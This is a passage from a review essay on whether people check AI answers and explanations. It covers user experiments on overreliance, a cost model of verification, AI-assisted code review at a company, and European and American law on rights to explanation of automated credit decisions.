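The differences between the groups were not significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people also have the evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the study can't show that it protected people. The estimates are also imprecise. Reasons for the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, which is close to the 4.6-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers that explanations caused in Kim and colleagues' experiment. An experiment with about 70 people per group would probably miss an effect of that size even if it were real.

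The two experiments differed in how often people looked at the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in Kim and colleagues' study, 61% never opened a source. The documents in the fact-checking study were short and already on the page, and participants were assured that they were reasonably reliable. Participants could also choose "do more research", which encourages more suspicion than having to pick an answer. Even in that study, explanations partly replaced reading. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

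Together, these results suggest that a written explanation does the most harm when people have it instead of the evidence. They support Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from material that lets them check an answer. They also suggest that a short argument for the answer can discourage people from using that material.

### Checking one cited claim

A hypothetical example shows how much a link or a passage can establish. A loan applicant wants to borrow 20,000 over five years and has paid her rent on time for three years. The loan officer asks a language model whether her rent record should count in her favour. The model answers that it should, because a 2022 credit bureau report found that borrowers with good rent records defaulted on 4% of their loans and other borrowers on 8%. It links to the report.

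To check that the source exists, the officer opens the link and finds the report on the bureau's website. This takes a few seconds and would expose an invented source.

To check whether the source contains the claim, she searches the report for "rent" and finds a table with the figures 4% and 8%. If the table had covered late payments instead of defaults, the citation would have failed this check.

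Checking an answer includes asking whether its claims support its conclusion. According to a note under the table, its figures cover loans of less than 2,000 that borrowers had to repay within a year. The figures are accurate, but they are weak evidence about a loan ten times as large that runs for five years.

*What is left out?* A year later the bureau published a larger study, in which the difference disappeared among borrowers with similar incomes. Nothing in the model's answer or the 2022 report would lead the officer to this study, so she will find it only if she searches for other evidence or asks a colleague who follows the subject.

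The aids in these experiments help with different parts of this check.

| Aid | The source exists | It contains the claim | The claim supports the conclusion | Something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the source | Helps | Helps, if she reads it | Helps, if she reads around the figure | Rarely helps |
| Passages copied from the source | Helps | Helps | Helps only if the passages include the note | Rarely helps |
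| A model-written explanation | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | May expose a gap in the argument | Doesn't help |
| A visible contradiction | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps | Doesn't help |
| A warning or expression of doubt | Prompts a check | Prompts a check | Prompts a check | Prompts a check |

Passages are less useful for the later questions because of how software selects them. The program that Irons and colleagues used looked for paragraphs with the same words as the answer. In the officer's case, such a program would probably return the paragraph with the 4% and 8% figures, but it might skip a note about loan size that doesn't mention rent.

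*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about food and health from a database of facts drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An answer can be wrong because the model misreports the facts it retrieved, the software retrieved the wrong facts, or the database is wrong or incomplete. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. The software recognises "gout" but not "spinach", so it never looks spinach up, and the only sign of this on the screen is a missing row in a table.

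The VArify system shows users the evidence before the answer, because people in an earlier trial tended to settle on the answer first. Six people with experience in food science tried the system. They traced some discrepancies back to the evidence and used their own knowledge to notice that the database was incomplete. But they had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the retrieved evidence if they didn't already know it. This limit would apply to any tool that shows users only the evidence behind an answer. The study was too small to show whether VArify makes people more accurate.

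### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Developers can also try to get users to check answers by warning them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice with 400 people. The first added a standard reminder to verify the information. The second coloured words to which the model had given a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The third removed the answer and left only the argument for it, so that readers had to work the answer out.

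Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, saw the model's advice and answered again. On the logic questions, they were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice, half of which was wrong. They would have been right 62.1% of the time if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it.

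On the logic questions, coloured words and hidden answers both made people more likely to resist bad advice. They also seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice, although that change was not significant. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between following good and bad advice on these questions, and none of the changes improved it for the jars. People's confidence was also a poor guide, since in some conditions it rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after the right one.

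The reminder's success is surprising, because other researchers have found that general warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to plausible but false AI output. In one study it describes, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements.

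The tasks may explain part of the conflict. Someone who gets a reminder about a logic question can reread the text and test the argument, but someone estimating the number of beans in a jar can't count the hidden ones. A medical student may also have no quick way to check a diagnosis. The evidence for the reminder also comes from only two logic questions in a session of about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. Blanchard and colleagues find specific warnings more promising. In one study, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

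Colouring words by the model's uncertainty also directs readers to specific parts of an answer, but they may be the wrong parts. A model can assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" while assigning a high probability to a false date. The colours would then draw attention to the harmless word and away from the error.

Another approach is for the model to express doubt in ordinary language. In a 2024 experiment also led by Kim, people looked up medical information with an AI search engine. Some of its answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others used impersonal wording. According to Irons and colleagues, the first-person phrases lowered people's trust and raised their accuracy.

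Expressions of doubt in a model's answers can help people find errors only if they appear in the right places. Steyvers and colleagues asked models to write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and readers were more confident in the answers when the explanations sounded surer. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis only simulated a system that always matches its wording to its probability, since no group of participants used one.

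Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. People who know that an answer is doubtful don't necessarily know the right one. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, their choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Expressions of doubt are therefore most useful to people who can check the answer, for example by looking it up or asking an expert.

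### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

The experiments so far measure what people do with a justification. Zhu and colleagues propose a score for the justification itself, which they call error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. A rater then judges the same answer with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the justification was correct. The score is the average of the raters' accuracy with the justification in the four groups:

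v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| The answer is | Judgement without the justification | Answers | Correct judgements with the justification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Mistaken | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Correct | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Mistaken | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

Without the justifications, the rater judges 60 + 12 = 72 answers correctly. With them, the figure is 57 + 16 + 6 + 2 = 81, which looks like a clear success. But the rater now catches 8 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12. The score gives each group equal weight, however few answers it contains:

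v = ¼ (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.625

A rater who accepted every answer would score 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5. A rater who ignored the justifications and repeated the first judgement would also average 0.5. By this measure, the justifications in this example are a little better than useless, even though they raised overall accuracy by nine points. Developers should report the four figures as well as the average, because the average alone doesn't show that the justifications helped with right answers and did harm with wrong ones.

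Zhu and colleagues used this score to compare seven models on questions in mathematics and general knowledge. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Training on people's preferences had a similar effect in one case, a small model answering school arithmetic problems. Of the errors that raters missed without the justification, they caught 72% with it before this training and 60% after.

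Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made bad justifications more convincing. Alternatively, better models may fail mainly on harder questions, where any mistake is difficult to spot. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare justifications for the same wrong answers to the same questions.

Rewriting a justification in a simpler, more formal or more structured style didn't reliably raise the score. Adding expressions of doubt only to the answers the model was least confident about worked about as well as adding them to every answer. This seems to conflict with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, but they chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high. In an ordinary set of questions, a model may be confident of most of its wrong answers, so its confidence is less useful for deciding where to express doubt.

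Two methods did raise the score, both by adding information. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For general knowledge, a stronger model checked each factual claim in the justification, and the rewritten text marked the claims that failed, raising the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

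With the second method, if a stronger model marks a claim as false, readers may rely on that model instead of checking the answer. A mark that led them to a source would be better, because they could check the disputed claim themselves.

Language models produced these scores. Zhu and colleagues compared the models with the 19 students in their study of competition maths and found moderate agreement. That gives some support to using models as raters for maths problems, but it doesn't show that doctors or loan officers would react to a justification in the same way.

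### Newer models and expert users

Several of these studies appeared in 2026, but none of the user experiments described here used answers from that year's strongest models. Bo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues took their answers from GPT-4o in 2024, while Irons and colleagues and Warren and colleagues used small open models. Even the small model that Irons and colleagues used got all 15 facts right, so they had to ask it for "plausible but incorrect answers" to give participants errors to find.

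Made-up errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. A reader with the right passage can see at once that a false location contradicts the article. A newer model might more often make mistakes like the one in the officer's example, where every figure is accurate but the answer leaves out a study that changes the conclusion. Real errors would probably also be much less frequent than in these experiments, where 30% to 50% of answers were wrong, and people may be less alert when errors are rare.

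People who use a better model don't necessarily make better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used advanced language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

Like most studies of appropriate reliance, the larger experiments recruited members of the public. Experts might notice more of what is missing, as some of the food scientists did. But Lee and colleagues cite a study in which specialists in databases of this kind trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

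A useful next experiment would ask professionals to find real errors made by a current model in documents from their own field. One group would get the source with the relevant passages marked, another the model's explanation, and a third both. The researchers would count how many invented sources, misreported claims, faulty inferences and omissions each group caught. Marked passages would probably help people catch misreported claims, but there is little reason yet to expect them to help with omissions.

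## Do people check when checking takes effort?

People often have a way to check an AI's answer and don't use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants never opened a source, although the sources were one click away. Perhaps people are biased towards accepting a machine's answers, or perhaps they decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Higher pay or easier checks should help much more if the second explanation is right.

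### Bias or choice

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes automation bias as the assumption that an output must be right because a machine produced it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, give a related account based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, effortful kind. They suggest that people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead follow a rule of thumb based on their general impression of how good the AI is. An explanation can increase trust just by being there, because people take it as a sign of competence.

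Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. People compare the effort of checking with what they stand to gain from it, though not always consciously. For example, people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

The two accounts overlap, since accepting most outputs by rule of thumb can be a sensible way to save effort. But if people weigh the effort of checking against the harm from mistakes, they should rely less on wrong outputs when checking becomes easier or mistakes become more harmful, even if nobody forces them to think harder.

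### When skipping a check makes sense

Suppose 5% of the outputs a loan officer sees are wrong, each error costs her $100, and a check always finds the error. Checking an output then saves her 0.05 × $100 = $5 on average. If a check takes $8 worth of her time and effort, she loses $3 on average by checking, so it is rational to skip it. If it takes $3 worth, she gains $2 on average and should check.

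More generally, checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check finds an error, *L* is what the error would cost the person deciding whether to check, and *c* is the cost of the check. If the officer's checks find only half the errors, the average saving falls to 2.5, and even a check that costs 3 isn't worth making. People who are bad at checking therefore have less reason to try, so an observer who sees them skip a check can't easily tell whether they are unwilling or unable.

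People also have less reason to check a better model. At an error rate of 1%, checking saves an average of 1 per output, so a sensible officer stops checking even when the effort of checking is only 3, and she then misses every remaining error.

The officer could do better if she knew where errors were likely. Suppose a fifth of the outputs contain four fifths of the errors, and she can tell which fifth. The error rate there is 20%, so a check saves 20 on average and is worth making even at a cost of 8. The error rate among the other outputs is 1.25%, so she can reasonably skip them.

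The cost of an error often falls on someone other than the person who could check for it. If a wrong refusal costs the applicant 90 and the officer 10, checking saves the officer only 0.5 on average. She will skip a check that costs 3, although it would leave the two of them better off by 2 in total. An explanation alone can correct this only if it brings the cost of checking below 0.5. Otherwise, the bank would have to make errors more costly for her, for example by auditing some of her refusals, or reward her for checking. Courts can also shift the cost of errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

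### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people to test whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects whether people check it. Participants had to identify the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. In some groups, it also highlighted a path to that exit, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

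The first experiment varied the size of the maze. People who saw only the AI's suggestions accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy mazes (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in hard mazes (50 by 50), where solving the maze alone takes much longer than tracing a path. The later experiments changed the explanation and the reward.

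| What the researchers changed | Mazes | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to the suggestion | Easy, medium | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path to the suggestion | Hard | Fell |
| Replaced written directions ("left, left, up") with a highlighted path | Medium, hard | Fell |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | Hard | Fell to zero |
| Raised the bonus from $0.01 to $0.50 per correct maze | Hard | Fell |

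Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people who had them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. How easy an explanation makes checking therefore matters more than whether it makes checking possible. The result for the highlighted path is weaker than it looks, because only 15 people saw it and each received about three wrong suggestions. The true rate of accepting them could well be 7% or more.

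The fifth experiment measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which participants valued the two options equally. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the preferences were in the direction we would expect if people value explanations more when they save more effort.

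The account failed one test. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but found no clear effect. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but it is an easy explanation to give after seeing the result, and people in the fifth experiment valued the path more in medium mazes than in easy ones. A firmer test would first measure how much effort each check takes, then predict where overreliance should fall.

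Some of the experiments also don't separate people's willingness to check from their ability to do it. A larger maze or a list of written directions takes more effort, but it also makes mistakes more likely even when a person tries hard. The bonus experiment separates the two better because it changed only what people had to gain. Some people who accepted wrong answers when the bonus was one cent could have done better, and did when it was 50 cents.

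In Johnson's experiment with an invented disease, by contrast, people with more at stake accepted more wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, taking longer over a case was associated with greater success in keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it, but in the higher-stakes group it was not. One explanation Johnson suggests is that participants found it hard to validate their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure. This is consistent with the cost account, because a larger *L* makes little difference when *d* is close to zero. In the maze, people could check the answer reliably if they put in more effort, while in the diagnosis task they could study the picture for longer and be no surer of the answer.

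The loan officer's situation is more like the diagnosis task than the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect, but the officer can't use a feature-importance list to check a decision in the same way, however easy the list is to read.

### Making people think first

A designer can make people stop to think when they otherwise wouldn't. Buçinca and colleagues adapted cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

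The researchers tried three forcing designs. In the first, participants decided alone before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once, but didn't eliminate it. Participants still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have decided better alone.

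People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. A company that chose software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to choose the designs with which people miss the most errors.

Forcing also helped people more if they said they like effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a related difference in how much explanations helped people with their hard mazes, and didn't find one.

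Although forcing led people to accept fewer of the AI's errors, it didn't clearly improve their decisions. Miller notes that it produced no statistically significant difference in overall task performance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues report that it also made people follow the AI less when it was right. Forcing may have made people more reluctant to follow the AI in general without making them much better at judging its suggestions. People can still defer to a wrong AI even when they decide first. In the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, all participants decided first, but those who then saw explanations still gave up most of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

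*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) found a similar gap between effort and accuracy among 108 people answering questions about meals for diabetics. Asking participants to enter their own confidence made them engage more with the decision, and questions from the AI may have done so too, but neither significantly improved accuracy. Showing them the AI's confidence improved both engagement and accuracy. Each design had only 18 participants, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Still, the results fit fairly well with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, because they can use the AI's confidence to judge where checking is likely to help, while a request to reflect only adds work.

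### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks the recommendation itself is the problem. He compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Current explainable AI is like Bluster, giving reasons for its own answer and against the others. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would, like Prudence, offer evidence about each option, usually without recommending one.

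The loan officer would no longer see a score of 0.58 or a recommendation that she could accept without thinking. She might first consider approving the loan and see that nine years with the same employer counts in favour and two late payments count against. She could then look at the evidence for refusing, or for a smaller loan. Miller intends this approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time for and are accountable for, so it is probably not meant for an officer with 60 applications to decide in a day.

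Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. In its usual form, the weight of a fact *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

If 30% of borrowers who default have two late payments on file, compared with 10% of those who repay, the ratio is 3 and the late payments count as evidence that a borrower will default. A fact equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. In experiments, people who saw the evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who saw a recommendation.

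*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that giving people evidence for and against, without a recommendation, didn't improve their decisions, and that they engaged with the evidence only superficially. Without a recommendation, people can't simply accept the AI's answer, but they can still go with their first impression or choose whichever option has the longer list in its favour. Evidence on both sides also takes longer to read than a single answer. Miller's proposal may therefore depend, as ordinary explanations do, on users having enough time and reason to read what they are shown.

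### Checking at work

Professionals have careers and clients at stake, but they also have deadlines. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This is a reasonable way to reduce checking, since one good trial can spare thousands of doctors from judging the tool's reasoning case by case. But the study covers only clinicians' preferences, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong prediction.

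Some clinicians hardly use AI advice. Miller cites a study of AI advice on treating sepsis (Sivaraman et al., 2023) as evidence that people often largely ignore AI systems after an organisation introduces them. A doctor who ignores the advice can't be relying on it too much, but she hasn't checked it either. Her decisions alone don't show whether she examined a recommendation and rejected it or never read it.

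Programmers leave better records because they usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes become part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, changes per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month. Total output was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

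The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table gives the human review figures as numbers of changes per 1,000 that the company handled before the increase.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | about 650 |
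| Approval without a comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
| None | 110 | about 990 |
| All changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The number of changes that got a written comment rose by about two thirds, so people were doing more visible checking than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment. This looks more like a shortage of reviewers' time than growing trust in AI. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written by AI were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

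Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so many changes went without human review because of policy, not because a tired reviewer skipped them. The records also can't show how carefully anyone read, since a reviewer who approved a change without comment may have studied every line and found nothing wrong.

It is also unclear what the lost reviews would have caught. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, and developers didn't appear to need to fix AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems. Human review may have been partly redundant, the automated reviewers may have caught the same faults, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The company was also unusually keen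 on AI and set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may see smaller changes.

Public code shows a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and this share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of the gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents came into use.

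The clearest cases of people failing to check come from court filings. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings in which an AI had invented citations or other authorities, and have treated these as failures of professional verification. Lawyers know how to look up a case by name and can do it in a few minutes, so inability is an unlikely explanation. The sanctions also mean that lawyers bear some of the consequences of the error.

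Still, a lawyer may have skipped the check because she didn't know that the software could invent a case. In that case she misjudged *p*, and a warning might have helped her more than a larger fine. The number of sanctions also doesn't show how often lawyers check. Courts don't learn about invented cases that lawyers removed before filing or that nobody noticed, and the number could rise because lawyers use AI more or because their opponents are more vigilant.

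### Separating unwillingness from inability

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish four things that studies often treat as one: doubting an answer, trying to check it, succeeding, and acting on the result. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the answer, but far fewer directly measured doubt or checking. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have failed at any of these steps.

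An experiment could separate the errors people miss because they don't check carefully, or at all, from those they can't find even when they try. Professionals would review real AI outputs from their own field, with errors about as rare as they are at work. One group would work as usual. The other would have to check every output, with paid time to do it, and write down what they compared it with, so that they couldn't just click "approved". If the first group caught 30 of every 100 errors and the second caught 70, then people would normally miss 70 errors, 40 because they don't check carefully enough and 30 because they can't find them.

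A third group would work as usual but learn the true error rate beforehand. If it caught 45, mistaken beliefs about the AI would explain much of the missing effort. The researchers could also vary whether an error reduced the participant's own pay or a stranger's, to test how much people check when someone else would lose the money. The experiment would be expensive because, at an error rate of 5%, each participant would have to review 100 outputs to see five errors.

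An experiment could ask one group to work as usual and another to check everything, and show explanations to half of each group. If the explanations helped only the people working as usual, they would mainly be making checks easier or prompting people to make them. If they helped both groups, they would also be revealing errors that people couldn't otherwise find.

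## What should developers have to disclose, and to whom?

Because users often skip checks, and miss errors when they do check, somebody else may have to show that an AI system deserves trust. If the burden stays with the user, the loan officer must justify each refusal herself, so she needs evidence she can check in the time she has and the authority to overrule the model. If the burden falls on the developer, the developer must state what the model does reliably, test it on the kind of people who apply to the bank, and retest it after every change. The developer knows the model best but also profits from selling it. An auditor or regulator could act for both the officer and the applicant, but would need access to the model, the skill to test it and the power to stop its use. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions but will seldom examine a single one closely.

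The law in Europe and the United States mixes these arrangements. The rules also differ in whether they require an explanation of the system, which covers how it treats applicants in general and how often it is wrong, or of a decision, which covers what counted for or against one applicant. A bank can explain its system well and still leave an applicant with no idea why it refused her. It can also give her an accurate reason for the refusal when the system itself is bad.

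### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this was a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's non-binding preamble.

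The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, so it can't have been the assessment that led to the refusal.

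An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should get the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might meet this standard, but giving her a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse the agency from this duty, and it also has to explain why the real assessment differed from the score it sent her.

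The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation would break the law even if the customer found it helpful. But the judgment doesn't guarantee that she can check the explanation herself, and she may have to rely on an official to do it. If the evidence includes other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, so a company can't end the matter by claiming secrecy.

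The right also depends on who made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, under which a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules by saying that the lender made the final decision. In the running example, the officer may overrule the bank's model. The refusal may well count as automated if she almost always follows the model, but it probably doesn't if she weighs each application herself, and the applicant then loses her guaranteed right to learn the model's logic. French law avoids this result for decisions by public bodies. It covers decisions in which an algorithm only assisted, and entitles the citizen to learn how much the algorithm contributed and what weights it applied to her case.

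### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the provider that develops a system and some on the deployer that uses it. Three of its articles concern explanation and apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

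Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

If a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets her ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, so it would fill the gap that the GDPR leaves when the officer decides for herself.

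The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is among the uses whose deadline moved.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for credit, employment and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
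| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date didn't change. The applicant has therefore formally had this right since August 2026. It may not help her much yet, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

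A second change could weaken all three articles for years. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company may keep selling new copies of the same model under this exemption. Read literally, the exemption covers the bank's duties as well as the vendor's, so an applicant whom the bank refuses in 2029 using a model from 2026 might have no claim under Article 86. The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to improve an old design when they should.

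### American notices of refusal

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that deny credit to give the applicant their specific reasons in writing or explain how to get them. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Courts have said it is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct mistakes.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. It must describe the factors it actually considered and include every one that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It must disclose "age of automobile", for example, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The American applicant is therefore entitled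 to less information about the model's logic than she would be under the GDPR, but she doesn't have to prove that a machine made the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular said that a lender may not use a model if it can't give accurate reasons for the model's refusals. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed lenders that tick a reason on the bureau's sample form that doesn't accurately describe what their model used. Regulation B's commentary already says that ticking the closest item isn't enough.

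The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons, including that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and planned to cut back its own enforcement, and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the notice does not criticise any individual document, and that the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations remained unchanged. A lender with an opaque model must still give applicants accurate reasons, but the bureau is less likely to take action against one that doesn't. Other federal regulators and the states still have their own powers over many of the same lenders.

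### One refused loan

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant whose score was 0.58, and that the two late payments on her file belong to someone with the same name. They took 0.09 off her score. If the effects add up as the feature-importance list implies, a correct file would have given her

0.58 + 0.09 = 0.67

which is above the bank's threshold of 0.65. The mistake cost her the loan.

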